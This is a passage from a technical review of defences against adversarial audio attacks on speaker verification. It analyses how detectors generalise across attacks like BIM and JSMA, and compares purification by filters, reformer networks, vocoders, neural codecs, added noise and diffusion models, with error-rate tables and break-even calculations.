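The detector trained on BIM seems to have labelled every test recording genuine, and so missed every JSMA recording. About half of the test recordings are genuine, which would explain its accuracy of 48.61%. The study reports the same figure, to two decimal places, twice more for other detectors that failed. Random guessing would not repeat the figure so exactly, but labelling everything genuine would, because the share of genuine recordings in the test set stays the same. Changing the threshold would not have helped, because a detection EER of 50.55%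 means that JSMA recordings and genuine ones get much the same scores.

Detection generalised much better from JSMA to BIM than from BIM to JSMA. The detector trained on JSMA had an accuracy of only 57.73% on BIM, but its detection EER was 10.15%, so it gave most BIM recordings higher scores than most genuine ones. Li and colleagues do not explain the asymmetry. One plausible reason is that BIM makes faint changes throughout a recording, while JSMA makes a few large ones. A detector trained on BIM may learn to recognise faint, widespread changes, which are almost absent from JSMA recordings, and its pooling layer would average out the few altered spots. A detector trained on JSMA may learn to recognise local irregularities, which BIM recordings also contain in large numbers.

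The JSMA attack on which detection failed was also fairly weak. These tests appear to have used the smallest budget tried for each algorithm, since the accuracies match those reported for that budget elsewhere in the study. At that budget, JSMA raised the x-vector system's EER from 5.97% to 20.41%, compared with 60.22% at the largest budget. JSMA might have been easier to detect at the largest budget.

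### Fainter perturbations

The same collapse can happen without any change of algorithm. Li and colleagues trained detectors on BIM at three budgets and tested each detector at all three. Accuracy, in per cent:

| Budget in test | Trained at 0.3 | Trained at 1.0 | Trained at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.83 | 48.65 | 48.61 |
| 1.0 | 99.82 | 100.00 | 87.01 |
| 2.0 | 99.83 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

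A detector trained on large perturbations can place its boundary anywhere between genuine and heavily perturbed audio, and faintly perturbed audio then falls on the genuine side. The 48.65% in the table probably means that the detector caught only one adversarial recording, since the test set had only a little over 2,000 recordings. The pattern was the same for JSMA. A detector trained at a budget of 5.0 and tested at 1.0 scored 48.61%, while one trained at 1.0 scored more than 99% at every budget.

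The same pattern holds for images. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) reports that detectors trained on large perturbations did poorly on small ones, but that detectors trained on small perturbations worked reasonably well on large ones.

Li and colleagues conclude that defenders should train detectors on small perturbations. A detector needs the examples that are hardest to notice, whereas adversarial training benefits most from the most damaging ones. An attacker can still use a smaller perturbation budget than any used in training, but the attack will be less effective. Reducing BIM's budget from 1.0 to 0.3, for example, lowered the x-vector system's EER from 95.02% to 39.87%. A defender can therefore cover most of the budgets that matter for a single known algorithm.

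### A new surrogate model and a misplaced threshold

Detectors lose less accuracy when the attacker computes the perturbation with a different model from the one used for the training attacks. Detectors trained on attacks against the i-vector system were 99.65% accurate on attacks against the x-vector system, and those trained on x-vector attacks were 99.78% accurate on i-vector attacks. Accuracy was lowest, at 72.45%, for a detector trained on i-vector attacks and tested on r-vector attacks. Li and colleagues suggest that the scoring method matters more than the embedding, because the i-vector and x-vector systems both use probabilistic linear discriminant analysis, while the r-vector system uses cosine similarity.

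The detector's accuracy in that case was 72.45%, but its detection EER was only 6.27%. Accuracy depends on a fixed cut-off, normally a probability of 0.5. If the detector labelled nearly all genuine recordings correctly, as it did in its own test, it caught only about 46% of the adversarial ones at that cut-off. Most of those it missed still scored higher than genuine audio. With a lower cut-off, it would have caught about 94% of adversarial recordings while flagging about 6% of genuine ones.

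In an extreme case from an image study, *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021), a detector trained on FGSM examples labelled nearly every example of a weak PGD attack as clean at the usual cut-off of 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.001, it would have been more than 99% accurate.

A defender can make part of this correction without having seen the new attack, by setting the threshold on genuine audio alone. For the JSMA-trained detector, a threshold that flagged about 10% of genuine recordings would have caught about 90% of the BIM attacks. That threshold would turn away many genuine customers, but the detector would be far from useless. Two later papers therefore overstate the problem. Wu and colleagues write in their overview that Li and colleagues' detector cannot detect attacks from unseen algorithms. *LMD* (Chen, Wang and colleagues,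 2022) states that the performance of trained detectors "drops dramatically in unseen attacks", and turns instead to detection by score change. Both descriptions fit the detector trained on BIM and tested on JSMA much better than the one trained on JSMA and tested on BIM.

### Recognising the type of attack

A detector could also be used to identify the attack algorithm that produced a recording. This might help an operator choose a defence or link several attacks to one attacker. A recording that matches no known type might come from a new algorithm.

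Villalba, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks*, built an attack classifier from a type of network normally used for speaker recognition. The network condenses a recording into an embedding of ten numbers, which they call an attack signature. They trained it on genuine audio and eight types of attack: FGSM, BIM, and versions of PGD and Carlini–Wagner (CW) under different norms. They used only attacks that succeeded, and drew the maximum perturbation sizes and other settings at random from wide ranges, which helps prevent the detector from recognising only one strength of attack.

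The classifier labelled the attack type correctly 90.2% of the time for attacks on speaker identification and 84.6% for attacks on verification, although its training examples came only from identification. Most errors confused similar attacks. For example, it labelled 46.5% of $\ell_2$ PGD attacks on identification as $\ell_1$ PGD. These errors do no harm if the aim is only to reject attacks. The classifier labelled at most 2.8% of the recordings in any attack class as genuine for identification, and at most 4.5% for verification. Accuracy fell to 5% on attacks against a speech recogniser, which transcribes words, and about half of those attacked recordings were labelled as genuine.

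Villalba and colleagues retrained the network without any Carlini-Wagner (CW) examples to test it on attack algorithms missing from its training set. They first tested whether it could tell if two recordings contained the same type of attack. The equal error rate (EER) was 12.6% for known types and 41.5% for the CW types. They then tested whether it could detect that a recording contained an attack missing from the training set. The EER was 19% when all the test recordings were adversarial and 37.3% when genuine recordings were included.

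Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), in *AdvEst*, tried to improve the signatures by removing the speech. The words and the voice carry no information about which algorithm an attacker used, so the researchers trained the signature network on the perturbation alone. During training, they computed it exactly by subtracting the genuine recording from the attacked one. A new recording comes without the original, so a second network, a denoiser, estimates it. Subtracting this estimate from the new recording gives an estimate of the perturbation. Accuracy on known attack types rose from 92.23% to 96.30%.

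AdvEst's best-known result is an EER of about 9% for detecting unknown attacks, down from 21.36% for signatures trained on whole recordings. This result applies only if another detector has already established that every recording is adversarial. When the test included genuine audio, AdvEst's EER was 37.99%, compared with 42.86% for the older signatures. A deployed system receives mostly genuine audio, so 37.99% is the relevant figure. It doesn't exactly measure how well AdvEst separates adversarial from genuine audio, because the test grouped FGSM and PGD attacks with genuine recordings as "known". But adding genuine audio raised the EER from about 9% to 38%, so the main difficulty must be telling CW attacks from genuine speech.

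CW searches for the smallest perturbation that works, so it may leave less for a detector to find. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) reports a consistent result for attacks on image classifiers. When a classifier had to identify the attack algorithm from estimated perturbations, adding fainter $\ell_2$ PGD attacks to the data cut its accuracy from 85.05% to 72.11%.

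### Training on many attacks

Li and colleagues trained one detector on both BIM and JSMA, and it detected both almost perfectly. They suggest training on as many known methods as possible, but they did not test the combined detector on a third algorithm. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, doubt that wider training can solve the problem. Perturbations change with the target model, its training data and its loss function as well as with the algorithm, and many attack settings are continuous, so no training set can include every possible attack. Wang's team instead trains on genuine audio alone.

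A detector trained on known attacks can work on a new attack if the training attacks resemble it closely enough, just as speaker verification works on voices and accents it wasn't trained on. The best way to check this is to leave one known attack out of training and test the detector on it.

In *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024) used four attacks against four speaker models, including ECAPA-TDNN. They trained a detector on three of the attacks and tested it on genuine audio and the fourth. The detection equal error rate (EER) was 4.46% when the held-out attack was FGSM, 5.12% for $\ell_\infty$ PGD, 9.50% for $\ell_2$ PGD and 14.68% for $\ell_2$ CW. A detector trained on all four had an EER of 8.89% on the full test set. Leaving FGSM or $\ell_\infty$ PGD out of training did not raise this figure, but leaving out CW raised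 it to 10.67%.

These results are much more encouraging than those for the step from BIM to JSMA, but the test was also easier. When either version of PGD was left out of training, the other version and FGSM were still included. Only CW had no close relative among the training attacks, and it gave the worst result. Joshi and colleagues do not report the error on CW alone for the detector trained on all four attacks, so some of the 14.68% may reflect how hard CW is to detect even when it is included in training. They also reused the denoiser from AdvEst, but do not specify whether they used the version trained on every attack or the one trained without CW. If they used the first, CW was not entirely new to the system. All four attacks compute gradients with full access to the model. Joshi and colleagues leave black-box and adaptive attacks to future work, and they did not test a sparse attack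 such as JSMA.

Work on images suggests that a detector's accuracy on unfamiliar attacks depends heavily on what it measures. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) compares five detectors built using a fast gradient attack and PGD, then tested on four other attacks. One older method was 48.5% to 49.5% accurate, no better than chance, while another was 89.5% to 94.5% accurate. The paper's new method was 93.5% to 97.5% accurate and caught at least 98% of the adversarial images from each attack. Its reported accuracy and recall on a balanced test set imply that it also flagged 5% to 11% of the genuine images.

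## Cleaning the input with filters and models trained on genuine speech

Designers can build a purifier without adversarial examples, either by choosing a fixed rule, such as averaging neighbouring values, or by training a model on genuine speech alone.

The trained versions rely on the assumption that a model that has learned to rebuild genuine speech will not rebuild a perturbation. Wu and colleagues regard the perturbation as superficial noise. Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification*, call it redundant because attackers design it to be imperceptible. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a perturbation that may be redundant to a listener still moves the embedding a long way. A model that rebuilds speech very accurately will also preserve faint details, whether or not an attacker put them there.

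Let $R$ be the purifier. For embeddings of length one, the score of a purified adversarial recording differs from the score of the original recording by at most

$$\|e(R(x+\delta)) - e(R(x))\|_2 \;+\; \|e(R(x)) - e(x)\|_2.$$

The first term measures how much of the attack survives, and the second measures how much the purifier damages genuine speech. A purifier that returned its input unchanged would do no damage but would leave the attack intact, whereas one that returned the same recording for every input would remove the speaker's voice along with the perturbation. Training on genuine speech mainly reduces the second term. It does not limit the first term for a perturbation that an attacker has chosen, so the designer has to hope that training happens to make that term small too.

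A model trained on genuine speech can fail to clean the input if it is too accurate, because it copies the perturbation along with the speech. A model that is too crude removes the perturbation but also loses details that distinguish one voice from another. An attacker who knows that the input is cleaned this way can also look for perturbations that survive the cleaning.

### Classical filters

A mean filter replaces each value with the average of itself and its neighbours. A median filter uses the median of these values instead, and a Gaussian filter uses a weighted average in which the nearest values count most. If a perturbation adds 0.3, −0.3 and 0.3 to three neighbouring values, averaging them reduces the change in the middle value to 0.1. But if the perturbation adds 0.3 to all three, the average also rises by 0.3 and the filter removes nothing. A median filter usually removes a single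 large spike of the kind JSMA makes, but it also lets slow changes through.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested 22 transformations of the waveform or the features, many of them based on a specific guess about the perturbation. A low-pass filter removes high frequencies, on the assumption that the perturbation is higher in frequency than most of the voice. Quantisation rounds each sample to a multiple of a fixed step, which works best if the perturbation is smaller than the step. MP3 and similar formats discard sound that people can't hear, which may include part of the perturbation. How well each transformation worked depended on the attack. Two transformations of the waveform did best under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, while transformations of the features often did best under white-box $\ell_2$ attacks. Most of the 22 failed against attackers who took them into account.

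### Teaching a network to fill gaps in speech

Wu and colleagues replace the fixed rule with a trained network, which they call a reformer. It works on the acoustic features (24 numbers per frame) rather than the waveform. To train it, they corrupt the features of a genuine recording, feed the corrupted version to the network, and adjust the network so that its output comes closer to the original.

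One way they corrupt the features is time masking, which selects 15% of the frames in blocks of seven. It sets the selected frames to zero with probability 0.8, replaces them with other frames with probability 0.1, and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Seven frames cover about 70 milliseconds. *Adversarial Defense for Automatic Speaker Verification by Cascaded Self-Supervised Learning Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021), an earlier conference paper by the same group, gives this as a typical length for a phoneme, a single speech sound. The network therefore has to work out a missing sound from the speech on either side.

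Channel masking sets five neighbouring channels out of the 24 to zero for the whole recording. One time in six it masks nothing, so that the network also trains on complete recordings like those it receives in use. The last kind of corruption, applied with probability 0.15, adds Gaussian noise with variance 0.2 to the whole grid.

The training loss is the L1 reconstruction loss, the sum of absolute differences between the output and the original:

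$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t,f} \big|\, R(\tilde{x})_{t,f} - x_{t,f} \,\big|,$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the corrupted grid, $t$ counts frames and $f$ counts channels. Absolute error is smallest, on average, when each output is the median of the values that are plausible given the rest of the input. So the network tends to restore whatever the surrounding speech predicts and to lose whatever it does not. A perturbation is hard to predict from the surrounding speech, but so are some of the peculiarities of a voice.

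Of these corruptions, only the added noise closely resembles an FGSM or BIM perturbation. Its standard deviation is about 0.45, larger than the 0.3 per-feature limit that Wu and colleagues set for BIM on the r-vector system, assuming both figures use the same scale. But a network can learn to remove random noise and still fail to remove a much smaller change computed by an attacker.

The network is small, with three transformer layers in which the output for each frame can draw on every other frame. Wu and colleagues trained it on VoxCeleb2, which contains 2,442 hours of speech from 6,112 speakers. The training is self-supervised, meaning the target output comes from the recording itself, so it uses no speaker labels or adversarial examples.

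Wu and colleagues place nine copies of the trained network in series in front of the verification system, which scores the last copy's output. One pass leaves much of the perturbation, and each further pass removes more of it but also distorts the speech a little more. They chose nine copies to balance these two effects.

Wu and colleagues tried seven combinations of the three kinds of corruption, and the one that used all three worked best. Networks trained on channel masking without time masking did badly. One copy of a network trained on channel masking alone raised the r-vector system's EER on genuine audio from 8.87% to 22.59%, and adding a second copy raised it to 29.50%. Wu and colleagues think that time masking teaches the network to use context, and that reconstruction errors accumulate without it.

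On the x-vector system, one copy of that same network cut false acceptance under attack to 7.43%, the lowest of any purifier compared. But the system still rejected 61.90% of the true speakers' attacked recordings, so the network was one of the worst purifiers despite ranking best on impersonation alone.

### How much of the attack survives

The main test used 1,000 trials from VoxCeleb1, half target and half non-target. The attacker had full access to the verification model but did not know about the purifier. With BIM as the attack, the rates were as follows, in per cent:

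| System and purifier | False acceptance under attack | False rejection under attack | EER on genuine audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| r-vector, none | 72.30 | 64.29 | 8.87 |
| r-vector, mean filter | 29.74 | 29.00 | 27.59 |
| r-vector, median filter | 30.67 | 29.65 | 27.30 |
| r-vector, Gaussian filter | 32.16 | 32.68 | 30.80 |
| r-vector, nine reformers | 20.82 | 22.73 | 14.59 |
| x-vector, none | 67.29 | 82.25 | 6.59 |
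| x-vector, mean filter | 28.07 | 27.71 | 25.80 |
| x-vector, nine reformers | 26.21 | 27.06 | 11.29 |

The reformers beat every filter in all three columns because they do much less damage to genuine speech, not because they remove more of the perturbation. With the mean filter on the r-vector system, false acceptance under attack is only about two percentage points higher than the error rate on genuine audio, so the attack has lost nearly all its effect. The remaining errors come from the filter, which has blurred the voices. With the reformers the difference is about six points, so more of the attack survives.

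On the x-vector system, the reformers do only slightly better than the mean filter under attack, with a false acceptance rate of 26.21% compared with 28.07%. Almost all of their benefit is in the last column.

Wu and colleagues also tested the reformers against FGSM and JSMA, but published those results only as curves. False acceptance on the r-vector system fell steeply under all three attacks as they added copies, and the curves had similar shapes. This is good evidence that the defence does not depend on the attack algorithm, particularly for JSMA, which defeated a detector trained on BIM. The evidence is limited, though, because all three attacks altered the same acoustic features that the reformers clean and used gradients of the unprotected system.

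Fine-tuning the verification model can partly offset the damage to genuine audio. Wu and colleagues ran the VoxCeleb1 training recordings through the nine reformers, mixed the results with the originals, and fine-tuned the model on the mixture. Three training passes over this data lowered the r-vector system's EER on genuine audio from 14.59% to 11.99%, and six passes lowered the x-vector system's from 11.29% to 8.29%. They report, without giving figures, that purification remained as effective as before. But fine-tuning, like adversarial training, makes customers' stored embeddings out of date.

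Training with added noise may also help. The conference paper used ten copies of a similar network trained without added noise, and the EER on genuine audio rose to 17.32%, compared with 14.59% for the nine later copies trained with it. The EER under attack was 22.94%, close to the later error rates. Because the number of copies also changed, it isn't clear how much of the improvement on genuine audio came from the noise.

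### Why the defence loses once genuine trials outnumber attacks

The reformers affect every call but help only when someone attacks. For true speakers on the r-vector system, the reformers prevent 64.29 − 22.73 = 41.56 false rejections per hundred attacked trials. They add 14.59 − 8.87 = 5.72 false rejections per hundred genuine trials. The total number of errors is the same with and without them when the number of genuine trials per attack is

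$$r^* = \frac{41.56}{5.72} \approx 7.3.$$

This is close to the break-even ratio of about eight in Wu and colleagues' plot. For the mean filter, the same calculation gives 35.29 / 18.72, or about 1.9, which is close to the ratio of about two where the plotted curves for the filters cross.

The break-even ratio depends much more on the damage to genuine audio than on the strength of the purification. If fine-tuning leaves the purification unchanged, it reduces the added errors to 3.12 per hundred and raises the ratio to about 13. A perfect purifier, which would bring false rejection under attack down to the original 8.87%, would raise the ratio only to about 10 if it damaged genuine audio as much as the purifier does without fine-tuning.

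With one attack per thousand impostor attempts, the reformers prevent as much harm from false acceptances as they add if letting in an attacker is about 110 times as harmful as letting in an ordinary impostor. That ratio may be realistic for a bank but is unlikely to be for a smart speaker.

### Autoencoders, Defense-GAN and a vocoder

A generative model learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data. Using one as a purifier extends the assumption about rebuilding speech. It assumes that genuine speech fills only a small part of the space of possible recordings, that a perturbation pushes a recording out of that part, and that the model can only produce outputs inside it. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) tested three such models in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks ...*.

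Defense-GAN, which comes from work on images, uses a generator $G$ that turns a vector $z$ of random numbers into a patch of spectrogram 80 frames long. Joshi and colleagues trained it on genuine speech. To purify a recording, they search by gradient descent for the vector whose output is closest to the input,

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2,$$

and use $G(z^*)$ in place of $x$. The search has to run for every patch, from several starting points, so it is slow. The outputs were also too smooth to identify speakers well. Joshi and colleagues therefore mixed each output half and half with the original spectrogram, which improved accuracy on genuine audio but let half of the perturbation back in.

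A variational autoencoder replaces the search with a second network. An encoder compresses the features into a short description, and a decoder rebuilds the features from it. A penalty in the training loss limits how much information the description can carry, so that ideally it keeps the speech but not the perturbation. Joshi and colleagues trained the autoencoder to recover the original speech from versions with added noise and echo.

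The vocoder, Parallel WaveGAN, generates a waveform from a spectrogram, which records the energy in each frequency band but discards phase, the exact alignment of the sound waves. The vocoder has to generate new phases, so its output does not match the input sample by sample even when the two sound alike.

Most of the tests asked a network to identify which of 40 LibriSpeech speakers was talking. The attackers knew about the purifier to some degree. In the weaker version, they ran the real purifier but computed gradients as if it returned its input unchanged. In the stronger version, they computed exact gradients through it, which was not possible for Defense-GAN. Accuracy, in per cent, with BIM budgets on the −1 to 1 scale:

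| Purifier | Attacker's gradients | Genuine audio | BIM, 0.001 | BIM, 0.01 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | exact | 100.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Defense-GAN | approximate | 95.9 | 23.6 | 2.8 | 60.9 |
| Autoencoder | approximate | 90.8 | 71.4 | 34.2 | 71.1 |
| Autoencoder | exact | 91.6 | 22.3 | 4.1 | 52.5 |
| Vocoder | approximate | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| Vocoder | exact | 97.0 | 36.4 | 0.8 | 37.5 |

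The vocoder appears almost perfect only when the attacker can't differentiate through it. Its near-100% figures are probably due in large part to the attacker approximating its gradient as if it left the waveform unchanged, which is inaccurate because a vocoder changes the waveform so much.

The vocoder's training data mattered too. A public version trained on the small Arctic collection of voices reached only 64.4% under BIM with a budget of 0.1 and approximate gradients, while one trained on VoxCeleb2 reached 97.2%. A model of genuine speech should therefore learn from a wide range of voices and recording conditions.

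Fine-tuning the speaker network on the autoencoder's output raised accuracy on genuine audio from 90.8% to 98.9%, but lowered accuracy from 34.2% to 12.7% under BIM attacks with a budget of 0.01. The attacks used approximate gradients both before and after fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues found no such loss with their reformers, perhaps because their attackers ignored the purifier. An operator who fine-tunes should repeat the attack tests afterwards.

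Results are much worse for verification than for identification. Joshi and colleagues tested the vocoder on verification with exact gradients. The vocoder raised the EER on genuine audio from 2.20% to 3.08%. With a BIM budget of only 0.0001, it cut the EER under attack from 48.89% to 23.98%, but with a budget of 0.001, the EER was 50% with or without it.

Exact gradients are only part of the explanation. Chen, Du and colleagues used the same type of vocoder to clean BIM attacks by an attacker who did not know about it, and the EER was still 65.75% at their largest budget, 15. If that budget is in steps of 16-bit audio, it is less than 0.0005 on the −1 to 1 scale. When a system has to tell 40 known speakers apart, the margins between them are wide, so a purified recording can be imperfectly restored and still be closest to the right speaker. Verification compares a score with a fixed threshold,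 so a smaller leftover effect is enough to change the decision.

### Neural codecs

A neural codec is a pair of networks that compress audio for storage or transmission. An encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a vector. The codec then replaces that vector with entries from learned lists, called codebooks, and a decoder turns the entries back into sound. Most codecs use several codebooks in turn, each of which describes what the previous ones missed:

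$$q_k = Q_k(r_k), \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k - q_k,$$

where $r_1$ is the encoder's output, $Q_k$ picks the nearest entry in codebook $k$, and the decoder receives the sum of all the $q_k$.

As an example with single numbers, suppose the first codebook contains multiples of 10 and the second contains whole numbers. The value 37.2 becomes 40 − 3 = 37. A perturbation that raises the value to 37.4 is removed, because the result is still 37. One that raises it to 37.6 changes the result to 38, so a change of 0.4 grows to 1. A third codebook of tenths would reproduce all three values exactly, including the perturbations. Rounding therefore removes most small changes but enlarges a few, and it stops helping once the codebooks are fine enough to reproduce the perturbation.

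In 2026, Bai and colleagues tested three ready-made codecs as purifiers for ECAPA-TDNN. The attacks used full access to the verification model but did not account for the codec, except that FAKEBOB used only the system's outputs. All figures are percentages, and those for the first three attacks are EERs averaged over versions with 10, 50 and 200 steps.

| Codec | EER, genuine audio | MI-FGSM | PGD, $\ell_2$ | PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | FAKEBOB success |
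|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 59.08 | 63.67 | 59.70 | 76.60 |
| DAC | 1.70 | 13.72 | 13.52 | 11.12 | 3.33 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 2.50 | 7.77 | 7.63 | 6.68 | 5.67 |
| AcademiCodec | 5.35 | 7.82 | 7.95 | 7.73 | 2.40 |

The codecs cut the EER under white-box attack from about 59–64% to about 7–14%. A codec and the verification model together need less than 0.02 seconds of computation per second of audio on a data-centre graphics card.

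DAC keeps the most detail. In Chen, Du and colleagues' comparison, the 16 kHz version of DAC ran at 6 kilobits per second, SpeechTokenizer at 4 and this version of AcademiCodec at 2. The codecs with lower bit rates damaged genuine audio more. With AcademiCodec, the EER under attack is two or three points above the EER on genuine audio, so most of the remaining errors come from the codec, as they did with the mean filter. With DAC, the gap is about 9 to 12 points, so more of the perturbation gets through.

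The rough calculation used for the reformers puts the break-even point under MI-FGSM at about 100 genuine trials per attack for DAC, 40 for SpeechTokenizer and 12 for AcademiCodec. These figures are based on EERs rather than errors at a fixed threshold, so they are not strictly comparable with the reformers' figure of eight. But they suggest that DAC, which purifies least well, may be the best choice of codec for a service that is rarely attacked.

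The codecs change the whole waveform rather than removing only the perturbation. SpeechTokenizer's output for attacked recordings had a signal-to-distortion ratio of −1.35 decibels, so it contained more error than signal when compared sample by sample with the clean recording. For the most part, it still sounds like the same person saying the same words. However, processing raised a speech recogniser's word error rate on the attacked recordings from 4.69% to 10.06%, which matters if the service also needs to recognise the caller's words.

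Cleaning works less well against larger perturbations. Chen, Du and colleagues, who mainly use codecs to detect attacks, also measured how well the codecs clean the audio. Their verification system had an EER of 2.88% on genuine audio without a codec. With the codec DAC, the EER was 3.32% on genuine audio and 15.84%, 29.31% and 40.75% under BIM with budgets of 5, 10 and 15. With FunCodec, the EERs under the same attacks were higher, at 27.93%, 50.97% and 66.16%. No codec they plotted both gave a low EER under attack and kept the EER on genuine audio as low as it was without a codec.

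DAC did much better in Bai and colleagues' tests, where its EER never exceeded 18.85% although the budget was nominally 30. The verification systems may explain much of the difference. Chen, Du and colleagues trained theirs without the usual data augmentation, which adds noise and echo to the training speech. Such a system may be more sensitive to whatever the codec leaves behind. The 7–14% range comes from a single verification model and may not hold for others.

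The number of codebooks is hard to choose for the same reason as the number of reformers. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, varied it from 2 to 32 for speech recognition. The codec damaged the speech when it used few codebooks and preserved the perturbation when it used many, so a middle setting looked best. This advantage largely disappeared when the attack accounted for the codec. Neural codecs clearly beat older formats when the attacker ignored the codec. PGD with a budget of 0.001 raised the word error rate of Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, to 38.46%. Opus, a standard format for internet calls, reduced it to 19.22%, and three neural codecs at about the same bit rate reduced it to between 8.94% and 11.07%.

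A purifier for speaker verification may not need a model of speech. In Bai and colleagues' tests, adding faint random noise kept the EER between 3.4% and 4.0% under the same three white-box attacks, lower than with any of the codecs.

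## Cleaning the input with added noise and diffusion models

Random noise cleans a recording better than a neural codec does, which is odd because the codec has been trained on many hours of audio and the noise generator has not been trained at all. Diffusion models combine the two approaches by adding noise to a recording and then removing it with a network trained on speech. Measurements from 2026 suggest that the added noise accounts for nearly all of the benefit, at least against attackers who do not take the purifier into account.

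### Why noise weakens a perturbation

The noise being louder than the perturbation can't fully explain why adding it helps, though that is the usual explanation. In the earlier hypothetical recording of 64,000 samples, changing each sample by 0.001 raised the score by 0.64. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, ten times the size of the perturbation. If the score changed linearly with the input, the noise would typically move it by about 0.025, up or down, and the perturbation would still add its full 0.64. The noise also doesn't hide the perturbation in any strict sense. The perturbation has an $\ell_2$ size of about 0.25, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01 along any one direction, including the direction of the perturbation.

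Noise helps because the score is a nonlinear function of the recording. The attacker chooses the sign of each change to match the gradients along one path from the original recording. Noise moves the recording off that path, where the gradient is different. Suppose the gradient entries there have the same sizes, but only 55% of their signs still match the perturbation. The changes that raise the score then only slightly outnumber those that lower it, and the perturbation adds (0.55 − 0.45) × 0.64 = 0.064. An impostor who started at 0.10 reaches 0.164, well below a threshold of 0.40.

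Verification networks can still recognize the speaker despite the added noise because developers usually train them on speech with added noise and echo. The networks learn to give a noisy voice much the same embedding as a clean one.

More noise disrupts the perturbation more thoroughly but eventually damages the voice too. Bai, Zhang and Li (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification*, added one random noise pattern to each recording before an ECAPA-TDNN model scored it. They used 1,000 trials and a 50-step PGD attack that ignored the noise. The EERs, in per cent, were:

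| Standard deviation of the noise | Genuine audio | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 91.68 |
| 0.002 | 1.16 | 23.19 |
| 0.005 | 1.55 | 5.61 |
| 0.01 | 2.28 | 3.73 |
| 0.02 | 3.68 | 4.76 |
| 0.05 | 9.73 | 9.52 |

At a noise level of 0.05, the attack no longer has any effect, and all the errors come from the noise. The best level against this attack is about 0.01, but a service that faces few attacks might prefer 0.002 or 0.005.

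### Averaging over several noisy copies

A single noise pattern may leave the perturbation effective or damage the voice, so in *Voting for the right answer*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) scored many noisy copies of the same recording. They describe adversarial examples as lying in small "blind spots" of the model. If the noise is large compared with the blind spot, most of the copies land outside it.

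Despite the name, the method does not count votes. It averages the scores of the recording and its $K$ noisy copies,

$$s_{\text{vote}} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} s_k,$$

where $s_0$ is the score of the recording without noise, and compares the average with the usual threshold.

Wu and colleagues tested it on a small ResNet against five-step BIM attacks, using 50 noisy copies. The error rates below are percentages at a fixed threshold. The paper does not give a unit for the noise level $\sigma$ or the attack budget. If both are in 16-bit sample units, a $\sigma$ of 60 is about 0.0018 of full scale and a budget of 10 is about 0.0003.

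| Defence | False acceptance, genuine | False rejection, genuine | False acceptance, budget 10 | False rejection, budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.24 | 2.56 | 89.38 | 91.94 |
| Median filter | 0.98 | 19.55 | 12.35 | 55.42 |
| Voting, σ = 1 | 2.25 | 2.27 | 89.13 | 91.10 |
| Voting, σ = 30 | 2.16 | 3.32 | 29.66 | 42.52 |
| Voting, σ = 60 | 2.14 | 4.95 | 9.43 | 21.77 |
| Voting, σ = 120 | 1.61 | 8.12 | 3.60 | 16.67 |

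The results for $\sigma$ = 1 support the idea of a blind spot that extends some distance around the attacked recording, because averaging over 50 random copies has no effect if the copies stay close to that recording.

As the added noise grows, false acceptances on genuine audio fall and false rejections rise. Noise in the test recording but not in the enrolled one probably makes any two recordings look less alike, so impostors and true speakers both score lower. An operator could correct part of this by lowering the threshold, using genuine recordings with added noise to choose the new value. Without that correction, the defence doesn't increase false acceptances, with or without an attack, but it rejects more true speakers.

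In Wu and colleagues' tests, the error rates under attack levelled off at around ten noisy copies. The average also includes the recording without added noise, which can raise the score above the threshold when there are too few copies. If an attacked recording scores 0.90, its noisy copies score 0.31 each and the threshold is 0.40, the average with five copies is 0.41 and the system accepts the impostor. With 50 copies, the average falls to 0.32 and the system rejects them. Leaving the original out of the average would avoid this problem, but Wu and colleagues did not try it.

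They had also trained their network without added noise. Adding noise at $\sigma$ = 120, roughly 0.004 of full scale, doubled the average of its two error rates on genuine audio. The ECAPA-TDNN model in the 2023 experiment, which had been trained on noisy speech, tolerated somewhat more noise before its EER doubled. A developer who plans to defend a model with added noise should probably train it on noisy speech first.

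### How a diffusion model adds and removes noise

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to make speech out of noise. To teach it, developers start from genuine speech $x_0$ and corrupt it in small steps. Each step shrinks the recording slightly and adds fresh Gaussian noise $z_t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\; x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\; z_t .$$

The small number $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise added at step $t$, and the list of all the $\beta_t$ is the noise schedule. Because sums of Gaussian noise are again Gaussian, one formula gives the result of any number of steps:

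$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; z, \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s).$$

After enough steps hardly any speech remains. A network $z_\theta$ receives $x_t$ and the step number and learns to estimate the noise $z$, by minimising the squared error $\|z - z_\theta(x_t, t)\|_2^2$. The reverse process then uses that estimate to take back one step at a time:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\; z_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t\, z'.$$

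The last term adds a little new noise $z'$, and the schedule sets its variance $\sigma_t^2$. This randomness lets the model generate varied speech when it starts from pure noise.

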